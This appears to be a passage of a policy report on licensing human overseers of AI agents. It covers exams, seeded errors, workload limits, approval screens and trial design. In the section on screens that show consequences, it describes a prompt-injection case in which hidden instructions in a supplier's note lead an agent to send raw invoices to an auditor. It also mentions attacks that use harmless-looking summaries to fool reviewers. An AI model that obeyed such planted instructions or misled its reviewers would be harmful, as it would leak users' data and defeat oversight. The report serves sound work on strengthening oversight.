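Exam items become less useful as candidates share them and agents stop making the errors they contain. At the airport, staff replaced at least 10% of the projected images each year, yet hit rates still rose toward the maximum. The images in QinetiQ's *National X-ray Competency Test*, a commercial exam for screeners, are updated annually, which would be too slow for an exam on overseeing AI agents.

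New logs may be harder or easier than old ones, so each version of the exam should reuse some old logs. If this year's candidates match last year's on the reused logs but score lower on the rest of the exam, the new logs are probably harder and the pass mark should fall. If scores rise only on the reused logs, candidates have probably seen them before.

Small changes to a task can matter when candidates may use an AI assistant. In one of Peh and colleagues' tasks, the AI made a certain mistake nine times in ten. Adding six facts that made no difference to a human candidate reduced that to four times in ten. An authority would have to repeat its AI check whenever a task or the model changed.

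### Alert in the exam, tired on the shift

The main objection to any exam is that it measures what candidates can do at their most alert, which may be better than what they usually do. They know that errors are present, their job depends on finding them, and they go home afterward. An overseer in the eighth hour of a shift may have the same knowledge and still approve a fraudulent payment, because much of the problem is attention.

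A longer exam would help only a little. The EU limits continuous X-ray screening to 20 minutes, but in Buser's laboratory experiment screeners maintained their performance for an hour, with or without breaks. In a four-month field study with sessions of up to an hour, hit rates fell over time only when screeners had many images to check per minute. Neither study tested sessions close to eight hours long, but the second suggests that an exam at a comfortable pace would miss the decline that occurs under a heavy workload.

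Unannounced tests at work can measure performance under real conditions. Suppose each overseer gets 200 seeded errors a year, spread evenly over eight-hour shifts, or 25 for each hour of the shift. If an overseer catches 70% of those in the eighth hour, the margin of error is 18 percentage points, which is too wide for the deployer to tell whether this person gets worse late in the day. But 40 overseers together face 1,000 errors in that hour, which reduces the margin to about 3 points, so the deployer can tell whether overseers as a group miss more errors then. If nearly everyone's hit rate drops, the deployer should shorten the shift instead of blaming the overseers.

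These tests have limits too. In a study that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners found about a third of the projected images unrealistic, and people who recognize a test may catch it without being better at catching real threats. Seeding also makes errors more common, which improves detection, so overseers will do better on a heavily seeded queue than on one without seeds. Deployers can also seed only the kinds of errors they already know about, so an overseer who catches 90% of fake invoices may still miss the first failure of a new kind.

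## What could be required instead of a personal license

Even a good exam changes only who oversees an agent. In their March 2026 framework for effective oversight, Gaube and colleagues treat the overseer's knowledge, skills and motivation as one of three groups of factors. The others are technical, such as the overseer's screen and automated warnings, and organizational, such as time, staffing and clear responsibilities. They judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

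The framework draws together existing research and does not test which factor matters most. But it includes a useful warning about arrangements that make people responsible without giving them the power to prevent harm. Licensing an overseer who cannot stop the agent would create such an arrangement, because the overseer could be penalized for harm they still had no power to prevent.

### Approving the company

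A government could approve companies instead of people, as the FAA has proposed for drone operators. The wholesale company would then need permission to run its accounts agent, and would get it only if it agreed to duties such as capping caseloads, keeping a complete log and regularly testing its overseers. Overseers miss errors because they lack knowledge, information, attention or authority, and the company has some control over all four.

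Financial regulators already lean this way. In May 2026, officials from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulation, questioned how far firms should rely on a "human in the loop" and suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more (Alexander, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, 2026). Some banks and insurers had raised similar doubts at roundtables in late 2025, where several participants wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes (Bank of England, 2026). Those firms would save money if regulators stopped expecting people to check every output, but the officials have no such motive.

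The FSB still wants people to approve some actions. Its draft guidance of June 2026 states that overseers need enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. The FSB also suggests that firms reward good oversight decisions and investigate staff who approve everything. *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that the final version, published in October, calls for clear, risk-based triggers for human approval and more intensive oversight of higher-risk uses. Requiring human approval is compatible with the officials' doubts if people approve the riskiest actions and the firm is accountable for the whole process.

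The UK also holds individual managers accountable. Under its Senior Managers Regime, regulators approve the people who run a financial firm's main functions, and can penalize a manager who did not take reasonable steps to prevent a breach. The person facing the penalty is therefore someone who can hire more overseers or shorten their shifts. The regime will stay as it is after the Mills Review, a report on AI in retail finance for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority. According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, the authority is expected to clarify how the regime applies to autonomous AI.

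Approving companies requires paying inspectors, and the paperwork burdens small firms most. Approval fails if inspectors accept training records as proof of competence, as they may under the EU's AI Act. Inspectors would learn more by asking how often each company's overseers catch real problems and how often they raise false alarms.

Liability needs fewer inspectors. If the wholesale company had to pay for all the harm its agents do to outsiders, it would have a reason to find out whether training, software or extra staff prevented the most errors. But this works only if victims can trace the harm to the company and the company can pay.

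Liability can also make people too cautious. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, studied patients in the US military health system, some of whom could not sue over their treatment. Hospitals treated those patients about 5% less intensively than those who could sue, with no detectable harm to their health. For overseers, the equivalent of the extra treatment would be a higher false alarm rate.

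### Limits on hours and caseload

American law already limits the caseload in one job that resembles oversight, screening cervical smears, in which technicians look for rare abnormal cells on mostly normal slides. In 1987 newspaper reports described laboratories that paid technicians by the slide and missed cancers. Congress responded with a law in 1988. Under its rules, a technician may examine no more than 100 slides a day, and supervisors must set a lower personal limit when a technician's performance calls for it. The laboratory must also recheck at least 10% of the cases that technicians class as normal. Because the rules apply nationwide, it is hard to tell how many missed cancers each one prevents.

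Nursing provides better evidence. In 2016 the Australian state of Queensland required some public hospitals to have at least one nurse for every four patients by day and every seven at night. McHugh, Aiken and colleagues (2021) compared 27 of these hospitals with 28 others. Over two years, patients' odds of dying within 30 days fell by 11% in the hospitals with the requirement and did not fall in the rest. Nurses do much more than watch for errors, so the size of the effect may not carry over to overseers of AI agents.

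Limiting hours alone can backfire. Landrigan and colleagues (2020) tested a schedule without 24-hour shifts for trainee doctors in six children's intensive care units. Trainees made serious errors about 50% more often on this schedule, but they also had about nine patients each instead of seven. The difference in errors disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the number of patients.

A limit for overseers should therefore cover requests per hour as well as hours per shift. If the wholesale company now assigns each overseer 60 requests an hour, a limit of 30 would double the number of overseers it needs. Like a license, the limit would tempt the company to let its agents act without approval, so the law would also have to specify which actions need a person's approval.

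Giving overseers more time may not be enough if they spend it badly. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* describes workshops where participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about focusing on borderline cases or the system's known weaknesses.

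### Fewer and better-chosen requests

Sending overseers fewer actions gives them more time for each, but any errors in the actions they aren't sent go through unseen. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, 20 of them wrong, and an overseer who reviews them all catches 12 of the errors. An automated filter instead sends the overseer 100 actions, which include 16 of the errors. The overseer has ten times as long for each action, but must catch 12 of those 16 errors, or 75%, to match the earlier result.

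Deployers can also choose which requests get extra scrutiny based on their consequences. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing in each prompt how easily the user could undo the action, and asking for extra confirmation if it is irreversible. The FSB's draft mentions requiring two people to authorize payments above a certain value. Fixed thresholds are easy to avoid, even by accident. An agent that pays $18,400 in two equal installments would not trigger a $10,000 threshold.

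People who are prompted less often do not necessarily answer more carefully. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people without software backgrounds. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants in one group reviewed every action themselves, another group left the review to an AI model, and a third set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and opening private data. For each of these categories, the third group could allow the actions, forbid them or be asked each time.

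The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9. But people with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the unwanted activity than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), and 14.5 points less than the AI reviewer. They also did not clearly save time once Yan counted the minutes spent setting the rules.

The rules let few unwanted actions through automatically. Participants chose to be asked in 114 of 140 cases and personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead. The three designs differed in several ways, so the experiment cannot show why people with fewer prompts approved more. A company that cuts its prompts should use seeded errors to check whether its overseers catch more of the errors in the prompts that remain.

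*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (May 2026), a survey of approval designs, describes screening by risk as the only approach said to offer both low fatigue and high security. The survey found no product that used this approach. Anthropic's automated check for routine approvals comes close.

### Screens that show consequences

Suppose a user tells an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the overseer cannot see the problem from the request alone.

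Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested four ways of displaying requests like this one. They split 80 volunteers equally among the four displays, and each volunteer decided on 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
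| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

People with the fullest display were better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones, not just warier. Their sensitivity (*d′*) was about 1.8, compared with 1.3 for people with the short description. Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Arranging the facts around the consequence reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated further 7.9 percentage points, but the true effect could be anything from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The volunteers were unpaid and saw far more unsafe requests than a working overseer would.

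The better screens take longer to use. At 33 seconds a decision, an overseer can handle only half as many requests as at 16, so a deployer that improves the screen must also reduce the queue or hire more people. The last display also did not help with violations that depended on a link across several steps. Volunteers approved seven of 30 such requests whether they used that display or the full log.

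A consequence display also depends on the software that works out the consequence. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people must be able to see what an agent is doing without relying on the agent, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites work on anticipated attacks that would use harmless-looking summaries to fool reviewers. Hossain and colleagues' monitor records what the agent does and ignores the agent's account of it. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations in a separate test. When the researchers let it block actions, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. For rules that software can check, an automatic block may therefore prevent more harm than a better display.

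### Seeded errors and second reviewers

Regular tests with seeded errors can reveal inattention that an exam misses. Reviewing 200 such errors a year, at two minutes each, would take an overseer less than seven hours. The deployer would also have to create the errors and make sure that none took effect. Deployers that write their own tests can make them easy, so an outside body should supply some of the errors. The results improve oversight only if the deployer acts on them.

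A second reviewer costs much more. If two overseers each catch 60% of errors and miss them independently, together they catch 84%. If either can stop an action and each has a 5% false alarm rate, the combined false alarm rate is nearly 10%. But the two may miss the same errors if they look at the same uninformative screen, and each may relax because the other is checking.

A second reader modestly improves mammography screening. Taylor and Potts (2008) combined studies of programs in which two people read each mammogram, with a further step to settle disagreements. These programs found about 8% more cancers than a single reader did and called back about 6% fewer women. The wholesale company might reasonably pay for a second reviewer when an action could do serious harm, such as deleting a database, but not for minor actions such as renaming a file.

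### Licensing the AI system

Eric Bressman and colleagues would move the test from the overseer to the machine. In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, an article in JAMA Internal Medicine in November 2025, they propose licensing clinical AI systems much as states license doctors. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, summarizes the plan:

- The system would pass tests of defined skills and then work under supervision in approved health centers, as new doctors do in residency.
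- Its license would specify which tasks it may do, for which patients and with how much autonomy.
- It would repeat updated tests every year, and clinics would report its results.
- A board could order changes, put the system on probation or revoke its license.

Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel proposed a similar plan in JAMA in April 2026. In an interview with Penn LDI, Bergman said that a system would have to score at least as well as the median recent test-taker on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam. Its license would last one or two years.

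Testing the machine has clear advantages, because an AI system can work through thousands of cases without getting tired, and revoking its license removes every copy at once. The exams are the weakest part of the plan, because leading models already beat experts on some written tests. The supervised period would be more informative. Bergman cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a tool for predicting a dangerous reaction to infection, as proof that a vendor's good results don't guarantee good results in another hospital. A yearly retest would be too slow for systems that change every few months, unless each major update required a new test.

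Bressman's plan would keep human overseers. The supervising clinician and the institution would be liable for higher-risk functions, and developers would become liable as systems gained autonomy. If the hospital set the pace at which a clinician had to approve the system's decisions, the clinician could have responsibility without power, a problem Gaube and colleagues warn about.

Some banks already issue a private version of this license. According to the FSB, they "certify" an agent for use within defined boundaries and record what it may do. The wholesale company could certify its maintenance agent to delete duplicate files but not to open payroll folders, and enforce the limit in software.

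### Whether a license helps an overseer refuse

Unlike these measures, a personal license follows people between jobs, so an overseer who lost it for approving everything at one company could not start again at another. An authority can also revoke it without shutting down the company's whole operation.

Like a license, a voluntary certificate would stay with overseers when they change jobs, and its issuer could withdraw it. It would be less burdensome than a license because it would keep nobody out of the job. Evidence from medicine suggests that exam scores would help deployers choose overseers, though a certificate without scores would help less. The main weakness is that careless deployers are the least likely to ask for a certificate.

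The best remaining argument for a license is that it could help an overseer resist an employer who wants faster approvals. American courts give this argument some support. Diana Mariani, a certified public accountant in Colorado, lost her job after she objected to her employer's accounting. In 1996 the state's supreme court let her sue, ruling that the accountancy board's rules of conduct could be a source of public policy that employers must respect.

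The rules have to be specific. Grace Pierce, a doctor at a drug company, opposed testing a medicine containing a large amount of saccharin. In 1980 New Jersey's supreme court accepted that a professional code can sometimes protect an employee who refuses to violate it, but Pierce lost because the Hippocratic oath did not clearly forbid the research. A rule to "take due care" might help overseers just as little, but an hourly limit on approvals would be definite enough to cite.

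A professional duty can even weaken an employee's legal protection against being fired. An Illinois company fired its lawyer, Roger Balla, after he tried to stop it from selling faulty dialysis equipment. The state's supreme court ruled in 1991 that he could not sue over the firing, partly because his profession's rules already required him to report the danger, whatever the consequences for him. California's supreme court gave company lawyers more protection three years later.

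Employers and clients also put pressure on license holders. In 2001 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen took one of its partners, Carl Bass, off its work for Enron after Enron complained about his objections to the company's accounts. The first officer on the Colgan Air flight that crashed in 2009 felt ill, and her certificate gave her grounds to refuse the flight. On the cockpit recording, she told the captain that she would have stayed at home if she had felt that way earlier, but that calling in sick now would mean paying for a hotel.

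In 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's boosters, argued against launching *Challenger* in cold weather. They didn't have the authority to decide, and their managers overruled them. These cases cannot show whether licensed employees refuse unsafe orders more often than unlicensed ones, but they suggest that a license helps little without a precise rule and the power to act on it.

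Governments can give overseers legal protection and the ability to hold an agent's action without licensing them. US law protects nuclear workers who refuse to take part in practices that violate nuclear safety law, whether or not they hold an operator's license. A similar law could protect every overseer of AI agents, including a bookkeeper who never took a licensing exam. It could also require software that lets overseers hold an action until someone outside the sales or finance team reviews it.

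The table sets the four causes of missed errors against the measures that address them.

| Cause | What a personal license does | Measures that address it more directly | How those measures can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of knowledge | Requires study and a test, which helps if the test resembles the work | Training duties on the deployer, voluntary certification, feedback on seeded errors | Deployers count attendance as competence, and careless ones ignore certificates |
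| Lack of information | Teaches overseers what to look for, but does not change the screen | Consequence displays and complete logs, which company approval could require | The software misses a consequence, or reading takes longer than the shift allows |
| Lack of attention | Adds the fear of losing the license | Limits on hours and requests, approval by risk, seeded errors, a second reviewer | Caseloads rise as hours fall, filters miss errors, and reviewers rely on each other |
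| Lack of authority | Gives some grounds to refuse, if the rules are precise | Legal protection for refusing, the power to hold an action, liability for the deployer and its managers | Employers apply pressure indirectly, and victims cannot trace the harm |

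## How to estimate the gain from a license and test it in a trial

Before adopting a license, an authority can estimate how many more errors overseers would catch with one. The estimate depends mainly on how well the exam predicts performance, how much overseers differ in skill, and who does the work of the people who fail. With plausible numbers, the gain is only a few percentage points. A heavier workload could cancel a gain that small, and detecting it would require a large trial.

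### A company with 100 overseers

Suppose a company's agents make 30,000 requests a day, and 100 overseers review 300 each. Suppose also that a new law requires every overseer to pass an exam. The values in the table are invented.

| Assumption | Value | Why it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that are errors | 2%, or 600 a day | Agents and tasks differ |
| Hit rate before the license | 60% | It depends on how subtle the errors are |
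| False alarm rate | 5%, before and after | A license may make overseers warier |
| Spread of skill | Standard deviation of 0.5 in *d′* | Overseers may be more alike |
| Exam's predictive validity | 0.3, or 0.6 in an optimistic case | Nobody has measured it |
| Share who pass | 70% | The authority sets the pass mark |

Sensitivity (*d′*) is the *z*-score of the hit rate minus the *z*-score of the false alarm rate. For these overseers, it is 0.25 − (−1.64), or about 1.9.

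Personnel psychologists have long used a formula for the benefit of choosing people by test score, which Cabrera and Raju, in *Utility Analysis*, trace to 1949. In standard deviations of skill, it gives:

average gain = predictive validity × (height of the bell curve at the cutoff ÷ share who pass)

If 70% of candidates pass, the cutoff is 0.52 standard deviations below the average score, where the normal curve's height is 0.348. Dividing 0.348 by 0.7 gives 0.50, so people who pass score, on average, half a standard deviation above the average candidate. With a validity of 0.3, they are only about 0.15 standard deviations better at the job than the average candidate.

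That raises *d′* by 0.15 × 0.5, or about 0.075. If the false alarm rate stays at 5%, the hit rate rises from 60% to 62.8%, or to 65.6% in the optimistic case, where the validity is 0.6. If the company replaces everyone who fails with people who pass, it catches 377 errors a day instead of 360, or 394 in the optimistic case.

The formula assumes that the company would otherwise choose people at random. When one selection method replaces another, Cabrera and Raju use the difference between the two validities. If the company's interviews already had a validity of 0.2, switching to the exam would raise the hit rate only to about 61%. The company would probably use a license in addition to the interviews, so the gain would depend on how much the two overlap.

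A validity of 0.3 is a guess, but the earlier experiment with 36 overseers of a coding agent suggests it is reasonable. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), participants fixed 28 of 71 defects that the visible checks did not reveal. Beginners in the programming language fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, and the correlation between skill and defects fixed was 0.34. But participants rated their own skill, and only six were beginners and seven advanced. Experience with AI agents did not predict success, which is a reason to test subject knowledge as well as familiarity with agents.

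Overseers' skill may vary less than the table assumes. According to figures in *How does age affect baseline screening mammography performance measures*, radiologists at the 10th percentile found 67.5% of cancers and those at the 90th found 89.3%. That corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 0.3 on the *z* scale. If overseers' *d′* varied that little, the license would raise their hit rate only to 61.7%. But overseers have no common training, so they may vary more than radiologists.

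### When nobody replaces the people who fail

If the company cannot replace the 30 people who fail, the other 70 must each review 429 requests a day, 43% more than before. At a validity of 0.3, the gain disappears if the extra load lowers the hit rate by three percentage points. At a validity of 0.6, the hit rate would have to fall by nearly six points to cancel the gain.

A loss of three points is quite plausible. *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* cites an estimate that doubling radiologists' reading rate increases the risk of omission errors by 25%. If the effect is proportional, 43% more requests would mean about 11% more misses. The licensed overseers' miss rate would rise from 37% to 41%, and their hit rate would fall to 59%, slightly worse than before the license. With a validity of 0.6, it would still be about 62%.

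Patent examiners, like overseers, approve or refuse requests. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2014) used data on 1.4 million applications to follow individual examiners through promotions that reduced their time per application. As examiners' time fell by about half, the share of applications they granted rose by 9 to 19 percentage points, and they searched less for earlier inventions. An examiner who finds no reason to refuse an application must grant it, much as an overseer who sees nothing wrong approves the request. The study did not directly count wrongly granted patents. The examiners also lost a larger share of their time per request than overseers would with 43% more requests, which would reduce it by 30%.

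Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues (2024), in *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate*, found 1.59 errors per 1,000 scans on shifts of up to 26 scans and 2.58 on busier shifts. They studied one medical center and did not adjust for the complexity of the scans. They suspect that busy shifts include more simple scans, in which case the true effect of workload would be larger than measured.

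### What would change the estimate

Estimates of licensing's effect on the number of workers range from a drop of almost a third to a modest rise, so the company might replace all, some or none of the people who fail. The table shows how the number replaced and other factors affect the result. Validity is 0.3 unless otherwise noted.

| Scenario | Hit rate | Errors caught, of 600 a day |
|---|---|---|
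| No license | 60.0% | 360 |
| Everyone who fails is replaced | 62.8% | 377 |
| Everyone who fails is replaced, validity of 0.6 | 65.6% | 394 |
| Nobody is replaced, and the load costs three points | 59.8% | 359 |
| The same, but studying adds 0.1 to everyone's *d′* | 63.6% | 381 |
| The company fills all 100 posts with the top 35% of a larger pool | 66.0% | 396 |

Training could easily matter more than screening. A modest gain of 0.1 in *d′* from studying is larger than the 0.075 from excluding the people who fail. In the coding experiment, participants saw their results after the first three tasks, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Dissanayake and colleagues had no comparison group without feedback, so practice may explain some of the rise. A company could also give such feedback without requiring a license.

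Doubling the number of candidates helps about as much as doubling the exam's validity, because the company can be choosier. But this works only if the extra candidates are as good as the others, the company sees the candidates' scores and not just who passed, and the best candidates accept its offers. Cabrera and Raju cite evidence that the best candidates often turn offers down.

The company could also send its 70 remaining overseers 30% fewer requests, which would restore their old workload. Nobody would review the other 9,000 requests, which would contain 180 errors if the company picked them at random. If they contained more than 27, the company would catch fewer errors than it did before the license, so it would need a good automated filter to choose which requests to leave unreviewed.

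Choosing a different agent might reduce the load more safely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. A similar proportional reduction would leave the 70 overseers with 8% more requests than before, instead of 43% more.

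### Designing the trial

A trial should assign whole teams at random, because colleagues share advice and often share a queue. Three groups would be more informative than two:

- Teams in the first group carry on as before.
- Overseers in the second group study and take the exam, but keep their jobs whatever their score.
- Overseers in the third group must pass to keep reviewing requests.

Comparing the first two groups gives the effect of studying, and comparing the last two gives the effect of excluding those who fail. Companies should cover the work of the people excluded as they would under a real law, by hiring or by giving colleagues more requests. Otherwise the trial would leave out the main drawback of licensing.

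Researchers should plant agent errors in overseers' normal shifts instead of holding a separate test. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six of them later read the same cases in a test session where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%. A trial that relied on a test session could therefore make both licensed and unlicensed overseers look much better than they are.

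The planted errors must also stay rare, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in 100 did. Planting 50 errors per overseer over 100 working days would raise the share of errors in the queue only from 2% to about 2.2%.

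Researchers should draw every group's planted errors from the same pool, because errors vary so much in difficulty. In the coding experiment, participants fixed 8% of the defects in one task and 75% in another. Researchers should also plant errors at the same rate per request in every group, so that an overseer with a heavier load receives more of them.

Researchers must also count false alarms. If the license only made overseers warier, their hit rate could rise from 60% to 65.6%, as in the optimistic case, while their false alarm rate rose from 5% to 6.7%. The company would then stop about 500 more correct requests every day. To detect the rise in false alarms, researchers would need about 3,000 requests in each group that experts had confirmed were correct, and more to allow for differences between overseers.

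Researchers should report the hit rate and false-alarm rate as well as *d′*. In *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, screeners' *d′* fell when researchers told them to flag more bags, even though their skill presumably had not changed.

### How many people it takes

Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give the standard formula. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between hit rates *P*₁ and *P*₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs this many planted errors:

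7.85 × [*P*₁(1 − *P*₁) + *P*₂(1 − *P*₂)] ÷ (*P*₁ − *P*₂)²

For 60% and 63% this gives 4,126. But a careful overseer catches many errors and a careless one few, so 50 results from one person provide less information than one result from each of 50 people. To allow for this, researchers multiply this number by 1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*, where *n* is the number of errors per person and *ρ* is the correlation between results from the same person.

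| Correlation within each person's results | Errors per group | People per group, with 50 errors each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,126 | 83 |
| 0.05 | 14,235 | 285 |
| 0.126 | About 29,600 | About 590 |

The last row fits the invented company best, because a standard deviation of 0.5 in *d′* implies a correlation of about 0.126. If the overseers were more alike, with a standard deviation of 0.3, the correlation would be about 0.05, which would make a gain of a given size easier to detect. But selecting overseers by exam would then help less. The license would raise the hit rate by only 1.7 points, and detecting that gain would take nearly 900 people per group.

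At a correlation of 0.126, planting 200 errors per person instead of 50 only reduces the number of people needed in each group from about 590 to about 540. Assigning whole teams instead of individuals increases the number, and *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* warns that even a low correlation can matter when many people are assigned together. If teams have ten members and colleagues' results correlate at 0.01, each group needs about 960 people instead of 590.

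Measuring every team's hit rate for a few months before the trial would reduce the number of people needed. If hit rates before and during the trial correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the earlier results roughly halves that number. Even so, the invented company could not run this trial alone, because with 50 overseers in each of two groups it could reliably detect only a difference of about ten percentage points or more. A regulator would have to combine many companies in one trial, using the same kinds of planted errors at each.

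If lawmakers have decided to introduce a license, they could phase it in instead. All teams would start without it and switch in random order, so that researchers could compare teams that had switched with teams still waiting. *The technological proposal based on enhanced recovery after cardiac surgery* describes a medical trial of this kind planned for five hospitals, with six two-month periods and an adjustment for changes over time. Phasing in the license lets every team eventually take part, but the trial takes longer, so the agents have more time to change during it.

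### How the trial could mislead

Companies that volunteer for a trial probably take oversight seriously already. Their overseers may gain less from a license than people whose employers never trained them, so the trial could underestimate the benefit for those who need it most. A regulator could avoid this by requiring companies that use agents for certain high-risk work to take part.

Overseers who know about the planted errors may change how they work. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, adding fake targets to a simulated breast-screening task helped people find more real ones, but the false alarm rate almost tripled, to about 20%. Planting errors at the same rate in every group keeps the comparison fair, although all the groups may be more alert than usual. The comparison would still be unfair if licensed overseers were more afraid of failing a hidden test because they could lose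 their license, and that fear might fade after the trial.

Telling overseers immediately about each planted error could also distort the results by making them watch more closely for the next one. In the coding experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Researchers could instead delay feedback until the end of the month.

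A model update during the trial could make agents' errors easier or harder to spot. If every team gets the update on the same day, comparisons between groups remain fair, although the result may apply only to the mix of versions in the trial. If licensed teams get it first, researchers cannot separate the update's effect from the license's. Researchers should record each agent's version and, where possible, require companies to update all groups at the same time.

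People who fail the exam may move to an unlicensed team in the same company. Weaker overseers would then leave the licensed group and join the unlicensed one, and the difference between the groups would exaggerate the license's benefit. Companies should give other work to anyone who fails until the trial ends. Researchers must also count every team in the group they assigned it to, even if the team drops the license because too many members failed.

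A trial inside a few companies cannot show how a national license would affect pay or the number of people entering the job. Researchers would need to track job advertisements, wages and the use of unreviewed agents after the law took effect.

### What result should decide the matter

The authority should decide before the trial how large a gain would justify the license. Suppose the invented company pays each overseer $50,000, and the license raises pay by 15%, as Kleiner and Soltas estimated for other occupations. The license then costs the company $750,000 a year, before fees and study time. Each additional percentage point in the hit rate catches 1,500 more errors over 250 working days. If a missed error does $250 of harm on average, including harm to outsiders, each point is worth $375,000 a year, so the license must add at least two points to cover the higher pay.

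| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| The license adds at least two points, chance is an unlikely explanation, and false alarms do not rise | Adopt it |
| Teams that only studied improve just as much | Require the training and exclude nobody |
| Hits and false alarms both rise, with no better judgment | Change the exam to penalize false alarms more |
| Overseers improve only where companies replaced those who failed | Limit workloads and wait until enough people have passed |
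| The license adds less than two points, or chance could explain the gain | Drop or repeal it |

Some results will be unclear. A trial large enough to detect a three-point gain has a margin of error of about 2.1 points, so an estimate of three would be compatible with a true gain of anywhere from 0.9 to 5.1 points. Because a license bars people who don't hold it from a job, its supporters should have to show that it works, even though dropping it after an unclear result could mean losing a real benefit.

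Governments rarely repeal licenses on the basis of evidence. Thornton and Timmons (2015), in *The de-licensing of occupations in the United States*, found only eight cases in 40 years of a state removing a license, and in four of them people soon tried to bring it back. Since the 1970s, about 36 states had passed sunset laws, which require periodic reviews of agencies such as licensing boards. Thornton and Timmons blame the small number of repeals on lobbying by license holders and the high cost of the reviews. Fees also usually cover a board's costs, so abolishing the board saves the state little.

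A sunset clause should therefore end the overseers' license on a fixed date, perhaps after four years, unless the legislature votes to renew it. The same law should fund the trial, appoint independent researchers and require them to publish the results at least six months before the vote.

A legislature could also require the trial before it creates a license. Some states already conduct "sunrise" reviews of proposed licenses. According to the Institute for Justice's *Too Many Licenses* (2022), Maine adopted a license after 15% of its reviews, Georgia after 26% and Arizona after 64%. The institute found that most reviews advised against a license but that organized pressure often led states to adopt one anyway.

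Temporary grandfathering could help with evaluation. The authority could exempt everyone hired before a certain date from the license requirement for two years but still have them take the exam, which would let researchers check how well scores predict performance on the job. Researchers could also compare people hired just before the date with people hired just after it, as Gray and colleagues did with internists. The authority should choose a date that has already passed when it announces the rule, because otherwise companies would rush to hire people who might fail.
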